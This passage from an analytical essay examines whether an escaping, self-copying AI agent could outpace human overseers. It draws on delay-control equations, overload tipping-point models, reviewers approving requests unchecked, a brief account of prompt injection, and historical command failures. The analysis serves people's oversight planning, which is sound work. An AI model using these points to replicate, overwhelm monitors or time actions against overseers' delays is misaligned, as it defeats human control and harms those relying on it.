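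Later work has extended the equations without testing them on real organisations. *Mathematical modelling of decision cycles in a competitive environment with neutral parties* (2022) combines them with models of competing populations, and *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Decision Making* (2023) looks for each side's best strategy in a single stylised case. We can use these models to work out what the theory implies, but not to estimate how much pressure would fragment a regulator or an AI company.

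### Fast on a false picture

An AI also has to orient, and it can do so badly. In *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Barath Raghavan and the security expert Bruce Schneier point out that physics protected Boyd's pilots from many kinds of deception. An enemy could hide from radar or jam it, but couldn't write a false reading into it. AI agents take in web pages, documents and the outputs of other software, and an adversary may have written any of these. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such material and the AI mistakes them for instructions from its user.

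Raghavan and Schneier conclude that a fast loop doesn't help when an adversary controls its inputs and outputs. Speed can even make matters worse by leaving less time for checks. They argue that a system can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

This is a real weakness in an AI trying to outmanoeuvre its overseers, but the slogan overstates it. An agent that does in one minute what takes a person 50 could spend another ten minutes checking and still finish well ahead. It would have more trouble finding something reliable to check against. Raghavan and Schneier argue that an AI can't reliably verify its own inputs, because an attack that corrupts its judgement also corrupts the verification. Extra time would then help only if the agent could find independent evidence.

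An AI's false picture of its situation also gives overseers only limited protection. If a forged notice fools the bank's agent into paying the wrong account, the agent's speed lets it send more money there before anyone notices. An AI needs a fairly accurate picture to win a long contest with people who are trying to stop it, but it can do harm before they respond even if its picture is wrong.

Johnson uses Boyd's emphasis on orientation to criticise automating command decisions, arguing that human perception, emotion and rules of thumb matter in new and uncertain situations. Johnson also doubts that confining AI to small tactical decisions would limit its effects on the war as a whole. Overseers who automate their own decisions to keep up with an AI could therefore decide faster but understand less.

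Overseers could also misread the AI by assuming that it thinks as they do, an error that intelligence analysts call mirror-imaging. Boyd wanted to know what an adversary valued and feared, and he relied on fear and mistrust to bring about its collapse. An AI may have nothing that works like fear or mistrust, so overseers can't count on making it panic. They also shouldn't assume that a confusing series of actions is meant to confuse them. The bank's agent might switch accounts because of a faulty list of suppliers, and investigators who mistook this for a strategy would waste time looking for its purpose.

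### What Boyd adds to premises 1 and 2

Premise 1 claims that an AI can complete decisive steps within the overseers' response time. Boyd's main contribution to this premise is the idea that one response may not be enough. If the situation changes before the first response takes effect, the overseers have to start again, so they need more time than they measured for a single event. But the theory doesn't show that the AI's steps are decisive. For example, the bank could defeat the switching of accounts by suspending all payments at once.

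Boyd gives more support to premise 2, that pressure makes overseers incoherent as well as late, because he explains how lateness could turn into incoherence. But his evidence comes mostly from people in mortal danger, and he treated menace as part of what causes panic. A regulator who is two days behind an AI may be embarrassed but not afraid. Boyd's warning about speed without harmony also applies to the AI's side, so many copies of an AI would have to stay coordinated.

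## How delay alone can defeat control

Boyd expected slow organisations to lose because delay leads to confusion and mistrust. But delay can also defeat overseers who stay calm, trust each other and make the right decision every time, if the problem grows while they wait.

### Growth during the delay

Suppose an agent escapes and spreads by copying itself onto other companies' computers. The number of copies doubles every *D* hours, and the overseers' response time is *T* hours. By the time their action takes effect, the number of copies is

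*number at the first detectable sign × 2^(T/D)*

If the number of AI copies doubles every 2 hours and overseers take 24 hours to respond, it doubles 12 times, so a single copy becomes 4,096. A plan that suited the problem they first saw may be useless by then.

Because the number of copies grows exponentially with the delay, shortening the delay helps far more than adding staff. If the overseers cut their response time from 24 hours to 12, they face 64 copies instead of 4,096. To get the same benefit without responding sooner, they would need 64 times as many people removing copies, because each doubling of the workforce makes up for only two hours of delay.

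By the same formula, a slow response does little harm if the copies also multiply slowly. If they doubled once a month, a 24-hour delay would let their number grow by only about 2%. The number of doublings before the response takes effect matters more here than how fast the AI thinks.

### Correcting a problem with old information

Overseers often don't solve a problem with one action. They measure it, apply a correction that matches its size, and measure again. A simple equation describes this when the measurements are out of date:

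*dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)*

Here *x* is the size of the problem, *a* is the rate at which it grows if left alone, and *k* is the strength of the correction. The correction depends on how large the problem was *T* hours ago. Without a delay, the overseers would succeed with any *k* greater than *a*.

With a delay of *T*, overseers succeed only if *T* is less than arccos(*a/k*) / √(*k*² − *a*²). Engineers already knew that a particular correction can fail if it arrives late enough, but Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no choice of *k* works once *T* reaches 1/*a*. The doubling time is about 0.693/*a*, so overseers who correct in this way can keep the problem under control only if their delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times.

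Only the gentlest corrections get close to that limit. Stronger ones tolerate less delay:

| Strength of correction (*k/a*) | Longest delay, in doubling times | Longest delay if the problem doubles every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.35 | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 48 minutes |
| 10 | 0.21 | 26 minutes |

The limit exists because old measurements of a growing problem are too low. Suppose a problem doubles every 2 hours, which makes *a* about 0.35 per hour, and is now increasing by 10 units an hour. If the overseers' information is 4 hours old, it is about 40 units too low. To have any chance of stopping the growth, they have to remove at least 35% of what they see each hour, so their correction is at least 14 units an hour too weak. That shortfall is bigger than the 10-unit increase that caused it, so the problem grows faster and the next measurement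 is even further below the true size. If the information is only 2 hours old, the minimum correction falls short by just 7 units an hour, so the increase can die away.

A stronger correction makes up for the shortfall, but once the problem starts to shrink, old measurements are too high and the overseers keep correcting long after they should have stopped. Similarly, someone balancing a stick on their palm who reacts late and hard to a tilt can send the stick over the other way.

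The stick can fall either way, but the number of copies of an agent can't drop below zero. If the overseers overreact and remove every copy, they have won. The *aT* limit is therefore less absolute for a problem that people can eradicate, but delay still raises the removal rate they need. In the same equation, suppose copies double every 2 hours, the delay is 24 hours, and the overseers want to remove every copy within a day of their first action taking effect. They would have to remove 4,096 copies a day for each copy in their day-old count.

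### Prediction and complete shutdown

Overseers can get around the limit by correcting the problem they expect to find rather than the one they last saw. *Extremum Seeking Control* (2026) describes the standard method. The controller projects the latest measurement forward over the delay, accounting for orders that have been issued but have not yet taken effect. If the model used for this projection is perfect, the system behaves as if there were no delay.

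This works only after the first order takes effect. Until then the problem grows unchecked, so even perfect forecasters with a 24-hour delay would face 4,096 copies before removing any.

Prediction can't remove the effect of bad measurements either. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, prove that in the worst case any controller magnifies measurement errors by at least *e^(growth rate × delay)*, which equals 2^(T/D). They take 0.3 seconds as a typical human delay, which gives a factor of about 2.6 for a stick 1.5 metres long and more than 6 for one a quarter of that length. The shorter stick is harder to balance, as anyone can check with an extendable pointer, because it falls faster and the same delay does more harm. For the escaped agent the factor is 4,096, so small errors in counting the copies could ruin the response.

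The forecast also depends on knowing the growth rate. If the overseers think the copies double every 2 hours but the true figure is 1 hour 45 minutes, they will expect 4,096 copies after a day and find more than 13,000. *Robust Predictor Feedback for Discrete-Time Systems with Input Delays* (2012) finds that, in its example, the tolerable error in an uncertain parameter falls rapidly as the delay grows. The paper attributes this to the longer delay making the control problem itself harder, not to prediction. That explanation seems right, and overseers with a long delay are still better off predicting than not. But they shouldn't expect a forecast to make up for a delay of many doubling times.

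A complete shutdown is a simpler way to avoid the limit. If one order stops everything, the overseers don't need to match it to the size of the problem and can't make things worse by overcorrecting. The order only has to take effect within the window. A developer that can cut the power to every machine an agent uses may be able to wait 24 hours and still succeed, unless the agent has done irreversible harm by then. An automatic halt can shorten that wait.

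The shutdown has to be complete. If it misses one copy out of 4,096, and the number of copies keeps doubling every 2 hours, there will be 4,096 again a day later. After a partial shutdown, the overseers are therefore back to repeatedly correcting a growing problem with old information.

### How people handle delay

Berndt Brehmer of the Swedish National Defence College spent years testing whether people allow for such delays. Brehmer and Elg (2005), in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three types of delay. *Dead time* is the wait between a decision and the first response to it. A *time constant* is the time a decision needs to take effect, and an *information delay* is the time before the decision-maker hears about the result.

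His experiments used a simulated forest fire. Participants acted as fire chief, looking at a map of 324 squares with a base in the middle and eight firefighting units. Units moved one square per time step, while the fire spread with the wind. If a chief sent only enough units to fight the fire at its current size, it could be too large for them by the time they arrived.

In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder (2004) first gave ten students 28 simulated fires each. The test fires were either close to the base, where one unit was enough, or distant, where the fire would cover four squares by the time help arrived. The students could move their eight units before a fire started, and most spread nearly all of them across the map. They sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires, about three times as many as necessary, and 4.2 to the distant ones. They lost the base in only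 two of the 280 fires, or 0.7%.

In a second experiment, 40 other students had to keep their units still until a fire broke out. This time they lost the base in 84 of 800 fires, or about 11%. They learned to respond faster and with more units, sending an average of 2.5 units in the first time step by the end, up from 1.6 at the start. That average would have been right for an even mix of fires needing one unit and fires needing four. But the students sent about as many units to the close fires as to the distant ones, so they had not learned to adjust for the delay. The more successful students sent more units immediately but were no better at telling the fires apart.

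The gap between 0.7% and 11% is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in other ways. In the second, the simulation ran twice as fast and the students had to keep costs down. Brehmer and Nählinder also compare the number of squares lost, an average of 2 in the first experiment against more than 30 in the second. That comparison is unfair because they left out the fires that reached the base in the first experiment but counted each one as the loss of the entire forest in the second.

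Brehmer and Elg later tried to teach the adjustment directly. They gave 46 students 60 practice fires, showed them the right answer whenever they got one wrong, and then tested them on 30 more. Each fire needed one or two units. Students who had practised mostly on one-unit fires sent too few units to 27% of the two-unit fires in the test. Those who had practised mostly on two-unit fires made that mistake only 8% of the time, but sent an unnecessary second unit to about half of the one-unit fires. If the students had learned how fast fires spread and units travel, the mix of practice fires would have made no difference. An overseer whose past incidents mostly stayed small could similarly send too little to the first one that grows.

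The students still put out most of the fires, at some extra cost, by following a rule that Brehmer and Elg describe as "better safe than sorry". But they could see the fire spreading and the units moving. According to Brehmer and Nählinder, participants in earlier experiments had much more trouble with dead time and late reports, which they had to infer. AI overseers would often face those delays too.

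Other laboratory tasks give similar results. Hsiao and Richardson's *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making* reviewed 33 studies published between 1978 and 1997 and found that delays consistently worsened performance, with one exception. People tended to forget that their last correction hadn't taken full effect, so they made another, overshot, and then had to correct that. This is the failure the equation predicts for strong corrections. The results show that people can know about a delay and still fail to allow for it. Trained overseers might do better, since most participants in such studies are students with an hour or two of practice.

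### One week in March 2020

The UK government's response to Covid-19 is a real example of the harm a delay can do. On 16 March 2020 the government advised people to keep their distance from others, and to stay at home if they or someone in their household had symptoms. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. It cites modelling in which the earlier lockdown would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. That is 48% of first-wave deaths, according to the BMA's *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*.

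A 48% reduction means the extra week multiplied deaths by about 1.9, slightly less than one doubling. That factor is tiny compared with 4,096, but the week still added thousands of deaths because the epidemic was already large. Bad measurements contributed to the delay. The Inquiry says that by 13 March it was clear there were several times as many cases as officials had previously estimated.

The figure is disputed. GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* reports that the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as established fact. The figure comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which compared the real lockdown with a hypothetical one starting on 16 March.

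They have a point about precision, since nobody can observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown. The more the advice of 16 March had already slowed the spread, the fewer deaths the extra week caused. But the claim that the delay caused some deaths requires only that infections were still rising that week and that the lockdown reduced them more than the advice did.

The case is a weaker example of delay defeating a competent and united overseer, because slowness was not the only problem. The Inquiry also criticised a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of government. And although the government acted too late for those who died in the meantime, it could still bring the epidemic under control. The Inquiry's press statement, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, says that the lockdowns, including the late one, "undoubtedly saved lives".

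### Which AI activities could grow this way

A problem grows exponentially only if each part of it produces more of the same at a steady rate. An agent copying itself fits this best, as long as every copy can find and use another machine. An agent might also spread through accounts if each one it takes over gives it access to several others. In both cases, growth slows as the easy targets run out. If the agent can use only 1,000 machines, it will never reach 4,096 copies, however late the overseers act.

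AI research could also grow exponentially if better AI systems speed up work on their successors, though its doubling time would probably be much longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that AI research effort could grow at least 25-fold a year implies a doubling roughly every 79 days. Growth at that rate could still be a serious problem for the slowest overseers. A company that takes a day to respond would see little change in that time, but a legislature that takes two years would face a research effort more than 600 times as large.

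Many harmful activities don't grow like this. The bank's agent sends payments at a steady rate, so doubling the delay only doubles the loss. A fixed number of agents working at a constant speed also does the same amount of work each hour. The *aT* limit doesn't apply to such problems, because *a* is zero. Overseers can keep them in check despite a long delay if they correct gently enough, although they may have to tolerate a larger problem in the meantime. Leaking a secret or deleting the only copy of a file does harm without any growth, so overseers have to act before the agent does.

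The hazard analysis *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists slow overseers ("Control algorithm is too slow") among the ways people could lose control. If an AI acts too fast for people to react, they may have to act on predictions, and according to the analysis, their predictions of a fast, complex system may be poor.

This is a serious problem for overseers who hope to use prediction to overcome the *aT* limit. They might be able to forecast the number of copies without understanding the agent's reasoning if the agent keeps spreading at the same rate. But if the agent changed its pace or hid some copies, the forecast would be wrong, and a long delay would magnify the error.

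The hazard analysis identifies a possible cause but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It covers only people overseeing a single system in operation. It leaves out regulators, who are the slowest overseers, as well as interacting agents and AI that improves itself, which are among the activities most likely to grow exponentially.

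## How overloaded organisations lose coherence

Premise 2 claims that pressure makes overseers incoherent as well as late. A simple queue shows what being late looks like on its own. Suppose a security team resolves an average of 10 alerts an hour, one at a time. If alerts arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to handle, the standard formula for a single queue is

*average time from arrival to resolution = 1 / (resolution rate − arrival rate)*

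When 5 alerts arrive an hour, each takes 12 minutes on average. At 9 an hour the average is 1 hour, and at 9.9 it is 10 hours, so a 10% increase in work makes the delay ten times as long. At 10 an hour, the average delay grows without limit.

These are long-run averages. At 9.9 arrivals an hour, the backlog would take months to approach its average of 99 alerts, so a single busy afternoon does much less harm than you might expect from the formula. The team also works equally fast however long the queue is, so it can fall far behind and still recover. If arrivals drop to 5 an hour, it clears a backlog of 99 in about 20 hours.

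### When the backlog slows the work

People work differently when they have a lot of work waiting. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a mathematical model in which the backlog changes how well people work. They wanted to explain how a series of minor problems can end in disaster even when the organisation knows how to solve each one.

The organisational psychologist Karl Weick analysed the 1977 collision at Tenerife airport. A bomb attack elsewhere had diverted two Boeing 747s there. The crew of one, a KLM flight, were close to the limit on their working hours and had to cope with a runway too narrow for normal manoeuvres, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. None of these problems was especially unusual, but the captain eventually took off without clearance and hit the other plane, killing 583 people.

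The model calls such problems "interruptions" and counts them by the mental steps they require, so a plane with a serious mechanical fault counts for more than a routine arrival. Interruptions that nobody has resolved pile up in a stock, which changes according to

*change in stock = arrivals − correct resolutions*

An interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the stock of unresolved interruptions. Stress is the pace people would need to clear that stock in the time they want, divided by their normal pace. In the simulations, people normally resolve 10 interruptions a minute and want to clear everything within one minute, so a stock of 15 gives a stress of 1.5.

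Stress then affects performance along a curve shaped like an upside-down U. Up to a point, it makes people work faster, which reduces the backlog. Beyond that point, they lose track of what is pending, fixate on one explanation and make more mistakes, so they resolve fewer problems as the backlog grows. The result is *overload*, in which problems arrive faster than the organisation resolves them.

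An invented monitoring team makes this easier to follow. Suppose it works fastest with 20 alerts pending and slows down on either side of that, according to

*alerts resolved per hour = 12 × (1 − ((backlog − 20) / 20)²)*

If 9 alerts arrive every hour, its backlog changes as follows:

| Alerts pending | Resolved per hour | Change in backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.25 | +3.75 |
| 10 | 9.00 | 0 |
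| 20 | 12.00 | −3.00 |
| 29 | 9.57 | −0.57 |
| 30 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 31 | 8.37 | +0.63 |
| 35 | 5.25 | +3.75 |

The backlog holds steady at two levels, 10 and 30, where the team resolves alerts as fast as they arrive. The lower level is stable, meaning that the backlog returns to 10 after a small disturbance. The upper level is the *tipping point*, beyond which the organisation keeps getting worse even if the pressure stops rising. If the backlog is at 10 and 19 extra alerts arrive at once, it jumps to 29 and the team recovers. If 21 arrive, it jumps to 31 and keeps growing, even though later alerts arrive at the usual rate.

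Once the backlog reaches 35, cutting arrivals by a third doesn't shrink it, because 6 alerts still arrive each hour and the team resolves only 5.25. The ordinary queue would have started to shrink immediately after the same cut. This team needs a much larger cut, or someone else has to take over at least six of its alerts.

The simulations show the same sharp boundary. When Rudolph and Repenning doubled the arrival rate for one minute, the simulated organisation recovered. When they raised it by 120% for one minute, performance improved at first, but after about seven minutes it fell below the arrival rate and collapsed.

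Irregular arrivals are dangerous for the same reason. In one pair of simulations with the same average number of interruptions, the organisation collapsed only in the one where arrivals varied twice as much. It coped for more than 50 minutes, then failed within a few minutes. When Rudolph and Repenning repeated the exercise thousands of times, survival times at the lowest level of variation ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, depending on when an unlucky run of interruptions came.

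The danger depends heavily on how busy the organisation already is. If the invented team normally received 11.25 alerts an hour, its usual backlog would be 15 and its tipping point 25, so 11 extra alerts would tip it. At 12 an hour, the usual backlog would equal the tipping point, and any extra alert would start a collapse. An AI could therefore do lasting damage to oversight with a brief burst of activity if the overseers were already near their limit, and it would hardly need to speed up.

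### What to do before the tipping point, and after

Rudolph and Repenning argue that the usual advice for a crisis, to step back, question assumptions and consider new approaches, can make overload worse because the backlog grows while people think. They recommend questioning procedures when there is time to spare and following them without question when there isn't. Everest climbers, for example, often agree beforehand on a time when everyone must turn back, wherever they are. They can reconsider the rule at base camp, but near the summit they have too little oxygen to judge it well.

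Another recommendation is to drop some of the work. One night on an aircraft carrier, five planes were waiting to land and three had mechanical trouble. The crew sent the worst of them to an airfield on land, but it ran out of fuel on the way. Both pilots ejected unhurt, and the navy lost a plane worth at least $38 million. The other planes landed safely. An earlier study had treated the loss as a failure of coordination, but Rudolph and Repenning suggest that diverting the plane may have saved the rest by pulling the crew back from a tipping point. Overseers of AI could similarly reduce their workload by suspending some agents.

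Adding staff also moves the tipping point further away, but less than in proportion to the headcount, because people have to spend time coordinating. More staff can't remove the tipping point as long as enough stress makes people work worse.

Managers may find it hard to know when to do any of this, because extra effort works until an organisation reaches its tipping point. People therefore come to believe they can always handle a little more. Rudolph and Repenning propose watching for a rising backlog while output first improves and then falls. They present this as a pattern for others to test.

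The same caution applies to the whole model, because it is a simulation based on case studies such as Tenerife and on earlier psychology, not on measurements of a tipping point in a working organisation. *Organizational Resiliency* (Ashmore, 2020) applies the same ideas to the US warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. But that was one of the cases used to build the model, so the fit is not an independent test.

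The model depends most on the upside-down U, which originally described mice learning a maze under electric shocks. Rudolph and Repenning acknowledge that critics doubt whether it applies as widely as people claim. They defend it for urgent work that takes minutes or a few hours, and note that studies of stress lasting weeks or months often fail to find it. The model is therefore more convincing for a developer's night shift than for a regulator that takes months to reach a decision. It also assumes that people can't safely ignore any problem, but overseers can sometimes ignore low-priority alerts without much harm.

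### What comes apart

The model measures how much an organisation gets done, so it doesn't distinguish a team that has merely slowed down from one whose members are working against each other. Other research examines how pressure affects the group itself.

In 1981 the management researchers Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that threats make individuals, groups and organisations rigid. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, which summarises their paper, threatened organisations use fewer sources of information, move control up the hierarchy and fall back on familiar responses. Under threat, the deputy in the bank example might wait for the executive on the plane instead of suspending payments, and the long delay would return.

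But an organisation can become rigid and still stay united. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted that a group which blames an outside enemy and expects to win will become more united, with less dissent and more support for its leaders. Its members may still all share a mistaken view of events. If the group blames its own failings or expects to lose, they predicted weaker leadership, looser control and more open disagreement.

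By this reasoning, an AI developer whose own system misbehaves has more reason to worry about internal division than a government dealing with someone else's system. The developer's staff can easily blame the colleagues who trained the model, approved its release or ignored a warning. This extrapolates from a theory that predates such cases by decades.

The evidence for threat rigidity is mixed. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton based the theory on a review of other people's research, and much of the individual-level work dated from the 1940s and 1950s. More recently, *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reported three studies of groups whose members disagreed about a decision. People who felt threatened held on more stubbornly to their first opinions and processed information with more bias than people who felt challenged. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues,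 2025) reviewed four decades of research and concluded that the theory is popular but underdeveloped, and that researchers still need to establish which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions.

Rigidity can also help when a threat resembles earlier ones, because the familiar response may be the right one. This fits the advice to follow existing rules when overloaded. Rigidity is most harmful when the situation is new, as many problems with advanced AI would be.

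*The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) describes a group that fell apart within minutes. In August 1949, fifteen firefighters parachuted into Mann Gulch in Montana, where they joined a ranger already fighting a forest fire. They expected to control the fire by ten the next morning. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, went to scout ahead and told his second in command, William Hellman, to lead the others towards the river.

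Hellman normally walked at the back, where he repeated orders and checked that people had understood them. With him in front, nobody did this. The line stretched out, and some of the men weren't sure who was in charge. At about 5:40 p.m. Dodge rejoined them, then saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was coming towards them. He turned them round and told them to drop their tools. He then lit a second fire in the grass ahead and ordered them to lie down in the area it had burned, but nobody obeyed. The main fire caught them at 5:56, by the official timing, and 13 of them died.

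Dodge survived in the ashes of the fire he had lit. The two other survivors had stayed together and escaped through a gap in the rocks. Weick argues that the crew lost both its roles and its shared understanding of events, and that each loss made the other worse. Dodge's order to drop their tools took away what made the men firefighters. As they lost track of who did what, they had fewer ways to check what was happening, and as the situation made less sense, Dodge's orders lost their authority.

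Weick follows Freud in thinking that the group broke up before the men panicked, leaving each to face the danger alone. The more common idea is that panic comes first and breaks up the group. If Weick is right, overseers might also lose coherence without being frightened. But this case, like most of Boyd's evidence, involves people in mortal danger, so we can't tell from it whether a calm committee would lose coherence too.

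The evidence for what the men thought is thin. Weick relied on Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*, and Maclean interviewed the two remaining survivors almost 30 years after the fire, long after Dodge had died. *hang on to your tools* (2009) calls Weick's reading of the book "rather imaginative". The evidence for the broken line and the disobeyed order is much stronger than the evidence that the men lost their identity when they lost their tools. They may have disobeyed Dodge simply because lying down in a fire looked insane and he had no time to explain it.

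On either reading, Dodge had found a solution and couldn't get anyone to use it. This was a loss of coherence, because acting faster wouldn't have helped him unless the others had understood him. Preparation might have helped, and firefighters now learn about escape fires in advance. But a crew of near-strangers on a hillside is much easier to break up than a government department with permanent staff, written rules and records. Weick warns that sturdier organisations could fail in a similar way, but the case gives little indication of how often they would.

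Silence can have the same effect as disobedience. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* also discusses the KLM copilot at Tenerife, who strongly suspected that another plane was on the runway but said nothing when the captain began to take off, so the crew went ahead despite having the information it needed to stop.

### Three patterns of failure

The safety researchers Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, offer a broader classification, illustrated with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. They describe three patterns:

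- *Decompensation* occurs when an organisation uses up its capacity to adapt as problems cascade.
- *Working at cross-purposes* occurs when people do what makes sense for their own part but harms the whole.
- *Getting stuck in outdated behaviours* occurs when an organisation relies too much on what worked before.

Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, says that a decompensating organisation risks adapting in ways "too slow and stale" for the tempo of events. This is mainly lag, which can happen even when everyone agrees. Working at cross-purposes, as the bank's two quarrelling teams did, comes closest to what premise 2 describes. A united organisation can fall into outdated behaviour as easily as a divided one, as the crew's belief that the fire was routine shows.

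An overseer can therefore fail under pressure in several ways without becoming incoherent, and the remedies differ. Spare staff would help against decompensation, for example, but not against working at cross-purposes. The classification doesn't cover how often each pattern occurs, so we can't use it to work out which one an AI would be most likely to cause.

Automation further complicates coordination. *When AI Agents Misbehave* (Woods, 2025) discusses poor coordination in networks of people and software agents, and cites a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents which found that automated systems can interfere with the flight crew's work. Automated monitors may reduce the number of alerts overseers have to read, but overseers also have to coordinate with the monitors.

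### Firms that decided fast and held together

Pressure doesn't always make organisations narrow their attention. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Eisenhardt (1989) studied eight American microcomputer firms in 1984 and 1985, when technology and competition were changing so fast that information soon went out of date. The research team interviewed every top manager and reconstructed how each firm had made one or two major decisions. Four firms took six weeks to four months per decision, and the other four took six to 18 months.

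The fast firms used more information than the slow ones, though of a different kind. Their managers followed current figures such as orders, cash and engineering progress, often daily or weekly. One of the slow firms spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends. The fast firms also compared several options at once, so they had a fallback if their first choice failed. Most of the slow firms examined one option at a time, and two spent nine months on a single option.

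Concentrating power at the top did not make firms faster. The head of one slow firm worked alone on a new product for most of a year, until the other managers rejected the plan. Managers at the fast firms tried to reach agreement, and if they couldn't, the chief executive decided, often with the manager responsible for that area. Eisenhardt found that speed was linked to whether managers settled their conflicts themselves or waited for events to settle them, but not to the amount of conflict.

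One loss-making firm hired a new chief executive and, within six weeks, chose a new strategy, planned three product releases and drew up a new budget. This is strong evidence that pressure does not always make an organisation slow or incoherent. It also suggests that threatened organisations, which are thought to move control upwards and use less information, might not become faster by doing so.

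But the study covers only eight firms, and its "fast" decisions took weeks or months, so it provides little evidence about an emergency that lasts an hour. The slow firms may have had other problems that both delayed their decisions and harmed their results, and Eisenhardt calls the evidence linking speed to performance "tenuous". When a deadline arrived at two of the slow firms, the chief executives stopped consulting and imposed choices that nobody else had properly examined, much as threat rigidity predicts.

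Still, the fast firms' habits may explain why more information didn't overload them. They regularly collected the same figures and had practised discussing them together, so each new figure fitted into a picture they already shared. Handling an alert about an unfamiliar AI system in the middle of other work is a very different task. Some teams, including carrier crews on most nights, stay coherent even under such conditions, usually because they have prepared for them.

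### Approval without scrutiny

People can also avoid a backlog by approving requests without checking them. A reviewer who needs six minutes to examine an agent's request properly can handle 10 an hour. If 60 arrive in an hour, the reviewer can keep up by spending an average of one minute on each, but can properly examine at most one in six. The officers who approved AI-generated targets without examining them kept up in the same way.

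This kind of overload is especially hard to notice. Rudolph and Repenning assume that people discover their errors at once, so anything handled badly stays in the backlog. But a carelessly approved request leaves the backlog immediately, and the mistake may be discovered only weeks later, when it causes an accident. Rudolph and Repenning's proposed warning pattern, a rising backlog and then falling output, would therefore never appear. A manager who looked only at the number of closed requests would think the reviewer's performance had improved sixfold.

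Besides pressure, an agent's usefulness can also cause organisations to lose coherence. *Signals in the Noise* finds that people review an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, lose track of what it has done and gradually give it authority they never meant to hand over. The paper draws on published research and 14 expert interviews, and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Careless approval can also mislead the other overseers. The developer's records will show that a person approved every action, so the developer's leaders and a regulator may both believe that someone checked. They would then share a false understanding of events, although shared understanding is half of what coherence requires. To find out whether reviewers are really checking, they could compare the time reviewers spend on each request with the time a competent person needs, or add test requests that any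 careful reviewer would reject.

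## Command systems that were outrun by events

Models and laboratory tasks leave out much of what makes armies and governments hard to beat, such as reserves, legal powers and years of training. Three real failures and one war game include them, and surviving records give clock times for each case.

### France, May 1940

Germany attacked France and its neighbours on 10 May 1940, and within six weeks France asked for an armistice. The campaign, one of Boyd's main examples, was decided in a few days at the river Meuse. The Germans reached the river through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, where the French didn't expect a major attack.

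The first German troops crossed at Houx, in Belgium, before midnight on 12 May. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail*, the French corps commander there didn't hear about it until 7 a.m., and at first nobody could reach the army commander. The Germans therefore had at least seven hours to expand the crossing before the corps commander could respond.

The main crossing came further south, at Sedan, on the afternoon of 13 May. At 7 p.m. General Lafontaine, whose division held the sector, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. He took nine hours to give the order, as Weapons and Warfare recounts. His tanks attacked at dawn and did well until they met the tanks that the Germans had been hurrying across the river in the meantime.

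Poor communications and roads clogged with retreating soldiers caused some of the delay. But Lafontaine's training had also taught him to prepare attacks carefully, and French commanders expected any breakthrough to lose momentum, as breakthroughs had in the First World War. If they had been right, waiting would have been sensible, because the Germans would have been weaker in the morning. Lafontaine was slow to decide partly because he misunderstood what kind of battle he was in.

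The French also planned to strike the German bridgehead with two reinforced corps, which Weapons and Warfare calls their only attempt at a counterattack on that scale of the campaign. General Guderian, who commanded the German tanks at Sedan, didn't know about the plan and was already breaking out, with one armoured division left behind as cover. But the French general Flavigny hesitated and attacked even later than Lafontaine had. Guderian had moved fast on a mistaken view of the situation, and he avoided the consequences because his opponents were slow.

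The first argument against tempo as the cause of the French defeat at Sedan is that the sector was weakly defended, so the French might have lost to a slower attack too. Three days before the invasion, General Huntziger, whose army covered Sedan, said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there, according to Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector*. He assigned a single second-line division to the sector, and the corps commander concentrated on improving the defences further east. In the battle, about 60,000 Germans with 771 tanks fought 20,000 French soldiers with 300 tanks.

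Historians disagree about how to weigh these causes. Robert Doughty, in *The Breaking Point*, emphasises a French doctrine of methodical, centrally controlled battle, which left commanders ill-prepared to improvise. Karl-Heinz Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* argues that Germany was not carrying out a planned strategy of lightning war, and attributes much of the victory to luck, French errors and German tank commanders who exceeded their orders. Ernest May argues in *Strange Victory* that the Allies were at least as strong overall, and lost because they failed to anticipate the attack through the Ardennes.

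Of the three explanations, Doughty's is the closest to an argument about decision cycles. The other two are compatible with it, because the army had put its weakest troops in the wrong place, which left little time to respond. If a stronger division had held the river for two days, a nine-hour delay in ordering a counterattack would have mattered much less. Speed was therefore part of the cause, along with poor deployment.

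At first the French were only late, but within days they lost coherence. General Prioux, who commanded a cavalry corps, wanted to counterattack but found his units scattered. On 17 May he telephoned his superior for orders and was told he might be of use to a neighbouring army, as Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan* describes. This fits Boyd's sequence from lateness to disorder, but Boyd thought doubt and mistrust caused the disorder, and Prioux's resolve never weakened. His difficulties came from dispersed units and bad communications, which an enemy army breaking through the middle of a front would cause even if people trusted each other completely.

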